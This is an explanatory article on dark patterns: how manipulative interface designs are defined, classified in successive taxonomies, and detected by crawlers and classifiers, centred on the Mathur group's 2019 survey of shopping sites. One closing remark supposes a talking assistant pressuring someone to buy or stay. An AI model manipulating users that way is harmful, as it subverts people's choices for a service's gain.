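# Dark patterns: how manipulative interface design is classified and automatically detected

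## What dark patterns are and how detection is measured

A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface design that benefits a service by coercing, steering or deceiving its users. Common examples include a subscription that takes a minute to start but requires a phone call to cancel, a cookie notice with a bright "accept" button and a refusal option several screens down, and a shop that adds insurance to the basket unasked. Designers, computer scientists and lawyers have catalogued such designs since 2010. Regulators have begun to investigate them, and researchers now write software that searches websites and apps for them. The software's performance depends a good deal on which parts of an interface it can analyze and on how its developers define a dark pattern.

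Reloading a page can expose a fake countdown timer. In February 2021, Twitter user constanta_rosca reported in *Fake countdown timer on Fabletics.com* (2021) that the timer on a limited-time deal at the clothing retailer Fabletics restarted whenever the visitor refreshed the page. The online archive that holds the report does not verify its entries independently, so the case is only an illustration. The archive's page on this type of dark pattern, *Fake urgency*, describes Hurrify, an add-on that let Shopify shops display an animated countdown timer over a sale without writing code. By default, Hurrify ran the campaign again once the timer reached zero. In *Urgency and price reduction claims*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2023) called timers that restart on a refresh misleading and said they put unfair pressure on people to hurry.

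### Brignull's term and its neighbours

Harry Brignull, a user-experience consultant with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark patterns" in a blog post of 8 July 2010. Designers already used "antipattern" for designs that go wrong through laziness or error, but Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wanted a name for designs made carefully, and with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people. His first examples included airlines that slipped insurance into the basket, mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe, and supermarkets that bundle goods in different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. On the website he launched the same year, he defined dark patterns as "tricks used in websites and apps" that get people to do things they never meant to do, such as buying or signing up for something.

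Brignull left out scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot, because he was interested in the techniques of legitimate companies. He also left out designs that are merely bad, which he distinguished from dark patterns by intent. His own later account suggests that this test is shaky. In *A primer on design industry terminology*, the first chapter of his book *Deceptive Patterns*, he describes some dark patterns as profitable accidents. A writer explains a subscription's recurring charge carelessly, revenue jumps, and the business comes to rely on the money, perhaps without understanding where it comes from. A better test is whether the design benefits the service. A checkout form so confusing that customers give up is bad design and costs the shop money, whereas the careless subscription page earns it.

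Dark patterns also differ from persuasion. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), an automated survey of shopping sites, excluded features such as multiple product photographs and the offer of returns, which encourage people to buy without subverting their decision. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) describes a similar distinction in philosophy. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's conscious judgement, coercion forces or threatens, and manipulation subverts the decision so that it is no longer fully the person's own. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. This affects how to classify confirmshaming, Brignull's name for making people feel guilty about declining, because the pressure is plainly visible in a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I hate saving money".

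Countdown timers show how hard it is in practice to separate dark patterns from persuasion. A timer that counts down to the real end of a sale gives shoppers useful information, and both the Competition and Markets Authority and Canada's Competition Bureau, in *Fake urgency cues*, accept that true claims of this sort can help. Mathur and colleagues nevertheless counted all 393 countdown timers in their data as dark patterns, because a ticking clock hurries people who may not notice its effect. They judged 157 of the timers deceptive. A detector built on their broader definition would flag more than twice as many timers as a regulator interested in false claims could use.

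Nudges are even harder to distinguish from dark patterns because they work the same way. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word for initiatives that steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In the standard example, an employer enrols staff in a retirement savings plan by default, and more of them save because inertia keeps them in. An airline that adds unrequested insurance to a booking relies on the same inertia. Thaler and Sunstein have since denounced "sludge", their term for friction that costs people time or money without justification, but Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar point out that neither concept provides a standard for deciding which goals justify steering people. A pre-ticked box looks the same in a page's code whether it enrols someone in a pension or adds an unwanted charge, so telling the two apart requires judging who benefits.

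No single definition of dark patterns has become standard. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared 19 definitions from academic papers, legislation and agency reports. Eight leave out the designer's role, and ten mention neither a benefit to the service nor a harm to the user. Some definitions do not fit their own examples. One influential 2018 paper defines dark patterns as deceptive functionality but includes nagging, which repeatedly interrupts users without deceiving them. Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern", though he grants that not all of these designs deceive. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) uses another term, "gray patterns", for borderline cases.

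Mathur and colleagues define dark patterns as interface designs that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives. This definition suits detection better than most because it does not require proof of intent. However, it is difficult to apply because a web page does not show what its visitors would have decided under those conditions.

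### What a detector reads and what it returns

A detector is a program that checks a record of an interface for dark patterns. The record often comes from a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and saves what it finds. The crawler used by Mathur and colleagues saved the source code of each product page, a screenshot whenever the page changed, and an archive of the traffic between browser and server. It also split the visible text into small segments and stored the wording, size, position and colours of each.

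Each kind of record captures some designs and misses others. Page code can show that a script uses a random number generator to invent the number of people "currently viewing" a product. It doesn't show how the shop's server computed a number before sending the page, so the researchers set aside such messages, which they could not check. Visible text is enough to detect confirmshaming, since many of the refusals begin with "No thanks". Text alone is not enough at a shop like Greenfingers, which greyed out the option to decline marketing so that it seemed unavailable although clicking it still worked, but a screenshot shows the greying.

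Some dark patterns appear only when someone uses the site. A handling charge added on the last page of a checkout stays hidden until a person or program puts a product in the basket and clicks through to payment, so the detector needs a record of the clicks and the screens that followed. Others, such as false timers, can be caught only by watching a site over time, so Mathur and colleagues sent their crawler back to the same sites every four hours for five days.

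Detectors usually output a label, which is either yes or no or the name of a type, such as "countdown timer". Many also give a location, either a segment of text or a region of the screen, so that a human reviewer doesn't have to search the page again. A few give a reason for the label. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) describes one such detector and notes that an urgency message on a shopping site, for example, does not always mean the site's administrator intended a dark pattern. Other systems leave the labelling to people. The 2019 crawl produced groups of similar text segments for analysts to read.

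### Turning a definition into a test

An operational definition states a concept as observations that a person or program can make. Mathur and colleagues wrote one for deceptive timers, counting a timer as deceptive if the same offer was still valid after the timer ran out, whether the timer reset or stayed at zero. Brignull's definition of dark patterns as "tricks" is not operational, because two people can look at the same page and disagree about whether it contains a trick, and no further observation would settle the disagreement.

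Small differences in wording affect how a case is decided. According to the person who reported it, the Fabletics timer restarted when the page was refreshed, which matches the British regulator's description. The researchers' test requires someone to wait until the timer reaches zero. The offer would probably have continued after that, so the timer would likely fail both tests, but the first check takes seconds and the second may take days. The phrase "the same offer" also leaves room for judgement. Mathur and colleagues give the example of a mattress retailer's flash sale in which most of the discounted products stayed the same from day to day.

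### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless design flagged as a dark pattern, and a false negative is a dark pattern the detector misses. As an invented example, suppose a program checks 1,000 web pages with countdown timers, and human checkers have found 50 of the timers deceptive.

| | Deceptive timer | Honest timer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
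| Alarm | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If a data set contains 50 real cases and a detector raises 60 alarms, 40 of them correct, its precision is the share of alarms that are correct (40 out of 60, or 67%). Its recall is the share of real cases it finds (40 out of 50, or 80%). Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 in this example. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but which matters more depends on the use. A regulator who plans to send a warning letter after each alarm needs high precision, while a researcher estimating how common a practice is needs high recall.

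Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97% in the table, but this is not very informative because a program that never raised an alarm would reach 95%. Mathur and colleagues had the same problem while assembling their list of shops, before they looked for dark patterns. They tested commercial services that sort websites by subject on 500 sites they had labelled by hand, 57 of which were shops. Alexa's service was right 89% of the time but missed 93% of the shops. Labelling every site "not a shop" would have been right 88.6% of the time.

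Precision also depends on how rare the dark pattern is. If the same invented program runs on 1,000 pages of which only 5 have deceptive timers, it finds 4 of them. At its previous error rate on honest timers, it also raises about 21 false alarms, so its precision drops to 16%. A detector tested on a collection with as many dark patterns as harmless designs can therefore have much lower precision on the open web.

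Recall is harder to measure than precision. Researchers can check precision by reviewing only what the detector flagged, but to measure recall they must also search everything it didn't flag. Some dark patterns also appear in material the detector never examines. Mathur and colleagues present their total of 1,818 dark patterns as a lower bound because their method examined only text, and only on a sample of each shop's product pages.

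### Why people's labels are the yardstick

Both measures require a correct answer for each case. Observing a timer can supply much of that answer. For most other types, the definition depends on pressure, fairness or what a user would otherwise have chosen, so people usually label the examples and the detector is scored against their labels.

The labels depend on the definition the labellers use. Mathur and colleagues counted an opt-out tick-box as a trick question only if its text opened with an affirmative statement, such as one about wanting to send marketing email, because readers are more likely to misread those. They found 9 such boxes. Another 23 opened with the opt-out itself, and the influential classification of dark patterns they drew on would have included those too. A program that flagged all 32 would have a precision of 28% under the narrower definition and 100% under the broader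 one.

To find out how far labellers agree, researchers commonly compute Cohen's kappa, a measure of inter-rater agreement that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people label 100 pop-ups, and both label the same 20 as dark patterns and the same 65 as not, they agree on 85%. The first person used the "dark pattern" label 25 times and the second 30 times. Two people labelling at random at those rates would be expected to agree on 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70, or 60%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.85 − 0.60) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.60), which is about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

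In the study by Mathur and colleagues, two researchers examined a sample of 200 of the 1,768 text groups left after a first sift, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.74. The team discussed the disagreements, and one researcher then examined the remaining groups. The two had worked from a shared understanding of the literature, which is sensible but tends to raise agreement. Kappa measures consistency, so two people who overlook the same dark pattern still count as agreeing. If careful people reach only 0.74 with each other, a detector that agrees much more closely with one of them may have learned that person's habits.

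Detection scores leave three questions open. The first is whether the definitions capture what makes a design objectionable or mostly what a program can count. The second is where detectors fail, and whether the designs they miss are the ones that harm users most. The third is how much of this work applies to conversation. Brignull already treats the words an Amazon Echo speaks as its user interface, and a talking assistant can pressure someone to buy or to stay without showing a button, colour or clock that a crawler could record.

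## How manipulative designs have been classified since 2010

Most taxonomies of dark patterns began when someone collected designs that seemed objectionable, sorted them into groups and named the groups. Each taxonomy therefore reflects the designs its makers had available. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 named types, many of them overlapping, in eight academic works. Regulators have since added their own lists, some of which have been written into law.

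### The early collections

*Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (Lewis and Vassileva, 2024) compared more than a dozen schemes and found no documented method behind Brignull's list, only his personal observation and reporting. Brignull took his examples from shopping and travel websites. Sources disagree on the size of the first version. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts eight categories in 2010, while *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives an initial dozen. The list had 12 types by 2018, when Brignull added confirmshaming, and 16 after he revised it in 2023.

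Harry Brignull's 2018 definitions describe each trick from the user's point of view. A "roach motel", for example, is a situation that "you" enter easily and then find hard to leave. This helps shoppers recognise the trick, but a program would need a rule for how many steps count as hard.

Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk published *Malicious Interface Design* in the same year as Brignull's first post. Their material came from 22 undergraduates, who collected examples for a year, and from about 75 people at a hackers' conference. The categories cover all kinds of software and include interrupting users, confusing them, obscuring what they are looking for and manipulating their navigation. Mathur and colleagues criticize the published taxonomy for giving no examples and few details of how it was made. Without those details, a later researcher could not repeat the sorting.

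In *Tales from the Dark Side* (2016), Christoph Bösch and colleagues took established design patterns for protecting privacy, derived the opposite of each, and compared the results with known dark patterns. This produced types that examples from shopping were unlikely to suggest, such as "immortal accounts", which users cannot delete, and "address book leeching", in which a service collects a user's contacts. The method can find a harmful design before anyone complains about it, but only in areas where somebody has written down good practice. The paper's types lasted better than its eight broad strategies, which Gray and colleagues left out of their ontology because no later work had repeated them.

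In 2018 Colin Gray, a design researcher, published *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* with four co-authors. They collected examples from many domains over two months and sorted them under Brignull's headings. Then they sorted them again by open coding, which means reading the material afresh and letting categories emerge from it. The result was five strategies:

- **Nagging** repeatedly interrupts users with the same request.
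- **Obstruction** makes a task harder than it needs to be.
- **Sneaking** hides, disguises or delays relevant information.
- **Interface interference** favours some actions over others through the layout or styling.
- **Forced action** makes users do something extra before they can continue.

Lewis and Vassileva describe this scheme as organised around the designer's motives, whereas Brignull's is organised around context and content. Nearly all of the 2018 paper's categories reappear in later academic taxonomies, and several regulators adopted them. This reuse shows that the names are useful, but it is weaker evidence that the categories divide the subject correctly, because the later authors had read that paper.

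### Describing a design by its attributes

Mathur and colleagues, whose 2019 crawl of shopping sites sorted its finds into 15 types and 7 categories, also proposed a second way to describe them. They derived five attributes from the literature on online manipulation and from the types that earlier authors had named. Each attribute is a question that an analyst can put to any design:

- **Asymmetric:** does the interface place unequal weight or burdens on the choices it offers? A prominent "accept cookies" button beside a faint opt-out does. Only explicit choices count.
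- **Covert:** is the effect of the design hidden from users? A shop might list a third, unattractive option only to make another look better, and customers may not realise why it is there.
- **Deceptive:** does the design create a false belief, whether by a false statement, a misleading one or an omission?
- **Hides information:** does the design obscure necessary information or delay it, as when a charge first appears at the end of a checkout?
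- **Restrictive:** does the design reduce the choices available, for instance by accepting only sign-ups through an existing social media account?

A single design can have several attributes, so this approach avoids having to choose one heading. Mathur and colleagues paired it with six cognitive biases that dark patterns exploit, including the default effect (people tend to stay with whatever option they are given) and the sunk cost fallacy (people carry on with something because they have already invested in it). The sunk cost fallacy explains why fees revealed on the last page of a checkout work, since the customer has already typed in an address and a card number.

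*A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025) notes that later work added a sixth attribute to the original five to cover dark patterns from games. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar call it disparate treatment, meaning that a design puts one group of users, such as players who don't pay, at a disadvantage relative to another.

### The three-level ontology

By 2022 the main difficulty was that the same designs went by different names. The European Data Protection Board's guidance on social media, for example, had given new names to several known designs, which disconnected them from research that used the old names. Gray and colleagues tried to fix this with an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how its terms relate to one another.

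"An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge", a 2024 paper by Colin Gray and colleagues, draws on ten sources: Brignull's site, four academic taxonomies (Bösch's, Gray's from 2018, the 2019 crawl's, and one by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz) and five reports by public bodies. The team copied every named pattern word for word, which gave 245 entries, and traced where each had first appeared. They then grouped 233 of the entries by similarity, comparing definitions when the names differed. The other 12 were Bösch's eight strategies and four ordinary interface features, such as "feedback", from a British report. Revisions to two of the sources later raised the number of entries to 262 but added no new types.

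The ontology has three levels. High-level patterns are general strategies. The ontology keeps four of the five from 2018, moves nagging down a level and adds "social engineering", which plays on social norms and cognitive biases. Meso-level patterns are particular angles of attack, each defined by an expectation that the design subverts. A roach motel, for instance, subverts the expectation that an action is as easy to reverse as to take. Low-level patterns are specific means of execution in an interface.

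The classification published by Gray and colleagues has 64 types of dark pattern, with 5 at the high level, 25 at the meso level and 34 at the low level. Parts of the article give 65, with 35 at the low level, and some later papers repeat those figures. The number should change over time, because Gray and colleagues keep a versioned copy online and set out a procedure for extending it. A newly reported pattern can repeat an existing type, widen one or become a new one. They tried the procedure on a study of Japanese apps. "Untranslation", in which part of an app stays in a language its users may not read, widened the existing type "wrong language", while "alphabet soup" became a new low-level type.

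Gray and colleagues tested 30 draft definitions by posting them to an online community of more than 100 researchers, lawyers and regulators. A little over ten people gave feedback, mostly favourable. The team claims only face validity for the definitions, meaning that they look right to people who know the field. Face validity does not show whether two people working independently would give the same screen the same label.

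Lewis and Vassileva had the same aim but grouped the patterns differently. They drew the taxonomies as a network, merged patterns that seemed equivalent and ran an algorithm that finds clusters. The number of clusters varied between runs, so they ran it five times and kept the most common result, which was ten. Their consent cluster contains "trick question", "bad defaults" and interface interference, whereas the ontology places the first two under interface interference. The consent cluster groups designs by what happens to the user's consent, and the ontology groups them by how the interface is altered, so neither arrangement is wrong.

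### One design under every scheme

Insurance added to a shopping cart is a useful test case because it was among Brignull's first examples. Suppose a traveller books a flight, and at the payment page the cart also contains a travel policy they never selected. Small type shows the policy and its price, and the traveller can remove it with a link.

| Scheme | Where the insurance belongs |
|---|---|
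| Brignull's list, 2018 | "Sneak into basket" |
| Brignull's list, 2023 | No separate type; "sneaking" is the nearest |
| Conti and Sobiesk, 2010 | Probably "obfuscation", for the small type |
| Bösch and colleagues, 2016 | Outside the scheme, unless the insurer also receives personal data |
| Gray's five strategies, 2018 | Sneaking |
| Five attributes, 2019 | Hides information; partly deceptive; arguably covert |
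| Ontology, 2024 | Sneaking, then "hiding information", then "sneak into basket" |

The lists that cover shopping classify the insurance the same way, which isn't surprising given how much they borrowed from each other. Classifying it by attributes is less clear-cut. The insurance hides information because the traveller learns of it late. It is deceptive by omission if the traveller believes the total covers only the flight, though the line in the cart is accurate. It is not restrictive, because the link works, and probably not asymmetric, because the site never presented a choice it could have weighted.

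If the site instead shows a box marked "add travel insurance", already ticked, in normal type on the page where the traveller picks a seat, the design has almost the opposite attributes. The traveller gets an explicit choice, weighted towards buying, and nothing is hidden. In the ontology, the design moves from sneaking to interface interference, probably as "bad defaults". But *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, groups automatically added items with pre-selected add-ons. A detector trained on one set of labels and scored on the other would lose marks because the taxonomies disagree.

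The ontology is also hard to apply to the original version. Its meso-level pattern "hiding information", under sneaking, covers relevant facts that are withheld or delayed, while "hidden information", under interface interference, covers facts that are present but disguised or made to look irrelevant. The insurance appears late and in small type, so it fits both.

*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) avoids the naming problem by comparing a design with a written standard. A feature is a dark pattern if it lacks something the standard version provides and the difference benefits the owner to the user's detriment. An ordinary cart holds only what the customer put in it, so the airline's cart, which adds insurance for the airline's gain, counts as a dark pattern whatever the practice is called. This is closer to an operational definition than any of the lists, but somebody still has to write the standard,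 and an industry that pre-ticks insurance everywhere might write it differently.

### When people apply the labels

In *Playful but Persuasive*, Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) applied the ontology to 20 popular apps for young children. Two researchers played each app for an hour, then classified what they had recorded. After a pilot on five apps, they dropped the low level because they could not map designs to it reliably, and coded at the meso level instead.

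This is a problem for the ontology, whose creators expect low-level patterns to be the easiest to detect. The explanation may be that many low-level patterns describe shops, subscriptions and privacy settings, and a game for four-year-olds has few of these. Krahl and colleagues also needed a separate typology to describe the advertising.

Studies also count patterns differently. *Deception by Design* (2026), an audit of the ordering kiosks at McDonald's, found interface interference, sneaking, social engineering and obstruction on a single screen. Krahl and colleagues classified a design with several patterns only by the most prominent one. The same kiosk screen could therefore count as four high-level patterns in the audit but only one under their method, although both teams used the same taxonomy. Comparing prevalence figures from different studies means little unless the studies count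 patterns the same way.

Researchers also keep finding new types. Chen and colleagues had four interaction designers label web components, such as carts and sign-up forms, that language models had generated. More than 30 of the components had a fault that the ontology did not name, and the team called it "no way back". In their example, a shopping cart has no way to remove an item or reduce its quantity. If such a cart also included insurance that a traveller had not requested, the traveller would have to pay for it or abandon the booking.

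### Four grounds for objecting

The taxonomies classify designs but do not establish why they are wrong. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar set out four possible ethical objections to a design, each requiring different evidence.

The first is individual welfare. A dark pattern can make people lose money, privacy or attention. Chen and colleagues use infinite scroll as an example of lost attention, since it makes it harder to stop. In the insurance example, the loss is the price of an unwanted policy plus the effort of spotting and removing it. A researcher could estimate this loss by measuring how many people buy the policy under each design and how many later regret it.

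Collective welfare concerns harm to people beyond the individual user. An airline that adds insurance late in the booking can advertise a lower fare than an honest rival, which makes prices harder to compare and weakens competition. Trust in online shops may also fall. These effects are not visible in any single session, and the cost to each traveller might be trivial.

The third ground is regulatory objectives. A design can defeat the purpose of a law even when it leaves the user no worse off. If the law requires a customer's express agreement to any extra charge, adding an insurance policy the customer didn't request undermines the rule whether or not the customer minds. This is probably the easiest ground to apply, because the legislature has already decided what matters, but it covers only designs that conflict with a law's purpose.

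The broadest objection to dark patterns is that they can interfere with individual autonomy by denying people a choice, obscuring it or making it burdensome to exercise. If an airline adds insurance to a booking by default, travellers who would have bought it anyway lose no money, so the welfare objection fails in their case, but the airline still made the decision for them.

The objection based on autonomy is the hardest to limit, since advertising and ordinary defaults influence choices too. Applied strictly, it would rule out automatically enrolling staff in a pension. The objection based on welfare would allow the pension, but every design would then have to be judged by its results, which can differ between customers. The choice of objection also affects detection. A program that looks for unrequested items relies on the assumption that adding them is wrong in itself, whereas one that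 had to establish welfare loss would need data on the buyers.

### Whether the designs change choices

The main experimental evidence comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021). In its first experiment, about 2,000 American adults answered a privacy survey and then saw one of three randomly assigned versions of an offer for a data protection plan with a monthly fee. The control version had plain buttons to accept or decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as recommended, put refusal behind "other options" and worded it as not wanting to protect one's data. The aggressive version added pages of information that people had to wait through, followed by a confusing final question.

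| Version | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance of the plan, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. When dark patterns were present, the plan's price made little difference. Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, which suggests that a company could use mild versions without drawing complaints. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

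Each version combined several designs, so the first experiment could not show which of them increased acceptance. A second experiment tested them separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective, while loaded wording and claims about other people's choices had moderate effects. Messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance.

That last result matters for detection because countdown timers and low-stock messages are among the easiest designs for software to find. But *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on dark patterns, cites a later experiment by Koh and Seah in which deceptive countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. The two findings may be compatible. A shopper who already wants a product may respond to a countdown timer, while someone offered an unfamiliar monthly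 service may not. Until somebody tests both settings with the same materials, it would be unwise to call urgency either harmless or powerful.

The Luguri and Strahilevitz experiments used one kind of offer inside a survey and didn't charge anyone, so some participants may have clicked "accept" more freely than they would if they had to pay. The comparison between groups is still sound because these conditions were the same for everyone, but the absolute rates are less likely to hold in a real shop.

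Krahl and colleagues cite survey research in which people who recognised manipulative designs still frequently gave in to them. This counts against treating concealment as the essence of the problem. "Covert" may be the least useful of the five attributes for judging how much a design changes behaviour.

### What a screen can show

The ontology's template for low-level patterns helps separate what a detector can observe from what it must assume. Each definition names the interface element that the design alters, the user's mistaken expectation, and the undesired effect. For "sneak into basket", the altered element is an item in the cart that the user never added. A crawler can check this by recording its own clicks and comparing them with the cart. The mistaken expectation is that the cart holds only chosen items, and the effect is an unintended purchase. A crawler cannot observe either of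 these, because they depend on what the customer expects and intends.

The types differ in how much of the definition the observable part covers.

| What the label depends on | Examples from the ontology | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | Wrong language, auto-play, privacy maze | Screens, text and a record of the flow |
| Facts behind the interface | Low stock, high demand, reference pricing | Stock levels, sales and past prices |
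| Facts about the user | Bad defaults, emotional manipulation, privacy zuckering (tricking people into sharing more than they intend) | What users want, understand or would have agreed to |

Applying the label "Wrong language" is almost mechanical, since it refers to important information given in a language other than the official one of the user's country. A false low-stock message looks exactly like a true one, so labeling it requires knowing the actual stock level. "Bad defaults" requires a judgment about the user's best interest. Gray and colleagues say that low-level patterns are likely to be detectable by algorithmic, manual or other technical means. That holds for the first row of the table, but several low-level types, including false stock claims, are in the second.

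The five attributes also differ in whether a program can detect them. A program can measure asymmetry from the size, colour and position of two buttons, or from the number of clicks that each option takes. It can detect restriction if it explores every route. Detecting hidden information requires both a record of the flow and a judgement about which facts were necessary. Detecting deception requires comparing the claim with the truth. Covertness depends on what users notice, so a record of the interface cannot establish it.

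Researchers disagree about whether a label should depend on the designer's intent. Gray and colleagues define dark patterns "regardless of the designer's intent". Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, make intent the main difference between a deceptive pattern and a design mistake, and *DECEPTICON* also requires it. If intent is required, a screenshot alone could never justify a label. Chen and colleagues had the models write a design rationale for each component, which helped labellers infer its purpose when the visuals left it unclear. An airline's checkout page comes without a rationale, so a detector that required intent would need evidence of it from internal documents or would have to leave the insurance unlabelled.

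## Crawling websites and classifying their text

Because Mathur and colleagues did not require proof of intent, they could label a design from what a shopper sees. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, credit the Mathur group's 2019 crawl with pioneering the large-scale search for dark patterns. Programs found the shops, simulated purchases, and collected and sorted the text. Researchers then read the sorted text and decided what counted as a dark pattern.

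### Finding the shops

The team started with a list of the 361,102 most visited websites from Alexa, a company that measured web traffic. Alexa also published a list of shopping sites, but it did not fully disclose its criteria, and most of the sites on it had an average rank below 500,000. The researchers instead used Webshrinker, a commercial classification service, to find the shops in the general list. Alexa's classifier had failed a test on 500 hand-labelled sites. In the same test, Webshrinker missed 10 of the 57 shops and labelled 20 of the 443 other sites as shops. The wrongly included sites mattered less because a later step could catch them. Webshrinker found 46,569 shops in the full list, and a language detector cut these to 19,455 in English.

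Next, the crawler had to find product pages. The researchers ran a simple version of it on 100 shops, then labelled 714 of the web addresses it had collected as product pages or other pages. They used these to train a logistic regression classifier on features of the address alone, such as its length, the number of slashes and hyphens, and whether it contained "product" or "category". The classifier was right 83% of the time, which was good enough because the crawler used it only to choose which link to try next. The crawler counted a page as a product page only if it had a button such as "Add to cart", which it recognised by size, colour and wording. This check also helped to remove sites that Webshrinker had wrongly labelled as shops.

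The crawler kept at most five product pages per shop and stopped crawling a site after 100 addresses or 15 minutes. When the team checked 100 randomly chosen shops, the crawler had handled 86 correctly, returning product pages where there were any and nothing where there were none. The other 14 were offline, required a step the crawler couldn't handle, such as choosing a country, or had a button that it misidentified.

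The full run collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops. It collected none from more than 8,000 other English-language sites on the list, so the study's prevalence figures describe only the shops that remained.

### Simulating a purchase

A second crawler then tried to go through the steps of buying each product, without paying. The team built it on OpenWPM, a browser platform for measuring online tracking. It selected options such as size and colour, added the product to the cart, opened the cart and went to the checkout, closing pop-ups along the way.

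The crawler reached the checkout from 66 of 100 randomly chosen product pages. On another 14, it filled the cart but got no further, most often because the product required complicated choices, such as the dimensions of a rug. On the other 20, the software failed or could not find the right buttons. The whole run took about 90 hours on two ordinary computers.

These failures affect some types of dark pattern more than others. Low-stock messages often appear on the product page, which the crawler recorded even if it then failed to complete the purchase. Handling charges often appear only on the last page of the checkout, so a crawler that cannot get that far will miss them. The crawl found only five cases of hidden costs, probably mainly because of the crawler's limits rather than how shops charge.

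### Sorting 13 million pieces of text

The crawler cut each page into segments, the smallest visible blocks that contain text, such as a notice or a button. If a block filled more than 30% of the page, the crawler divided it further. Pop-ups and timers change a page after it loads, so the crawler also watched for changes and segmented any new text. The crawl produced about 13 million segments.

Many segments were repeats, since nearly every shop has a button that adds a product to the cart. The team replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became identical, and kept one copy of each distinct text. About 1.3 million segments remained.

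To group similar texts, the researchers turned each segment into a bag of words, which is a count of the words it contains, regardless of order. They dropped very common words and words that appeared in fewer than 100 segments, which left a vocabulary of 10,133 words. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, then reduced each segment to three numbers that kept more than 95% of the variation. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN grouped segments that lay close together and set aside isolated ones as noise. The team got nearly the same result with different settings, so they chose one that produced fewer clusters to read, 10,277 in total.

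Clustering grouped similar messages so that the researchers could look for dark patterns by skimming thousands of groups instead of reading more than a million texts. One researcher went through all 10,277 clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. In a second pass, the researchers read these more closely, looked at the screenshots and visited the websites. The kappa of 0.74 between two of the researchers comes from 200 of these clusters.

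That kappa covers only the second pass. In the first pass, a single person discarded 8,509 clusters, and the study did not measure how many dark patterns those clusters contained. The method was also more likely to miss dark patterns with unusual wording, because it dropped rare words from the vocabulary and could label a message unlike any other as noise.

### What the crawl found

The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of the total. Mathur and colleagues list the counts for every type on the project's website. A selection shows how uneven they are:

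| Type | Instances | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 | 581 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 |
| Activity message ("35 people added this item to cart") | 313 | 264 |
| Confirmshaming | 169 | 164 |
| Hard to cancel | 31 | 31 |
| Visual interference | 25 | 24 |
| Trick questions | 9 | 9 |
| Sneak into basket | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden costs | 5 | 5 |

The three most common types make up about 74% of the total. All three are short, formulaic messages that vary little from shop to shop, which clustering handles well. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to the dark patterns this method can find, but not to the ones shops use most.

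Mathur and colleagues call the 11.1% a lower bound, partly because they analysed only text. They also looked only at product, cart and checkout pages, not home pages, search results or account sign-up forms. The crawler never bought anything, so it missed whatever shops do after a sale, such as pushing more products. It also often failed to get through the steps leading up to payment.

However, the 11.1% figure includes true timers and low-stock messages along with false ones, so a stricter definition would lower it. Dark patterns were also more common on more popular websites (the rank correlation was −0.62, where a lower rank number means a more popular site). The study sampled popular shops, so applying the figure to all online shops would probably overstate how many use these designs.

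The crawl also showed that many shops don't write these messages themselves. For notices such as "Jane from Washington, DC just purchased this product", the team searched the recorded network traffic for the name and place to find the server that sent them. This search and manual checks identified 22 outside companies with code on 1,066 of the shops. The most common, Beeketing, was on 406. Its "Sales Pop" add-on had let shops enter invented sales data, and the e-commerce platform Shopify temporarily removed it as part of an effort against deceptive practices.

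Searching for a known supplier's code is quick and doesn't depend on wording or language. However, finding the code is only weak evidence that a particular shop uses dark patterns, because many of these suppliers also sell other marketing tools. Their code was on four times as many shops as the 264 where the researchers saw activity messages.

### Training classifiers on the results

Clustering is good for discovery because nobody has to say in advance what to look for, and an analyst who reads a cluster can recognise a trick that no taxonomy lists. However, it produces only a list of cases, not a program that can judge a new page. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and can then label new text without help, but it can only recognise the kinds of dark pattern its examples contain.

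Mathur and colleagues released their code and their final list of dark patterns, which much of the later work used as training data. Yada, Feng and colleagues were among the first to use the list this way, in *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). They describe an earlier attempt, from 2021, that automated only a search for keywords such as "opt-in" and "opt-out". For their own data set, they removed entries with missing or duplicate text, reducing the 1,818 dark patterns to 1,178.

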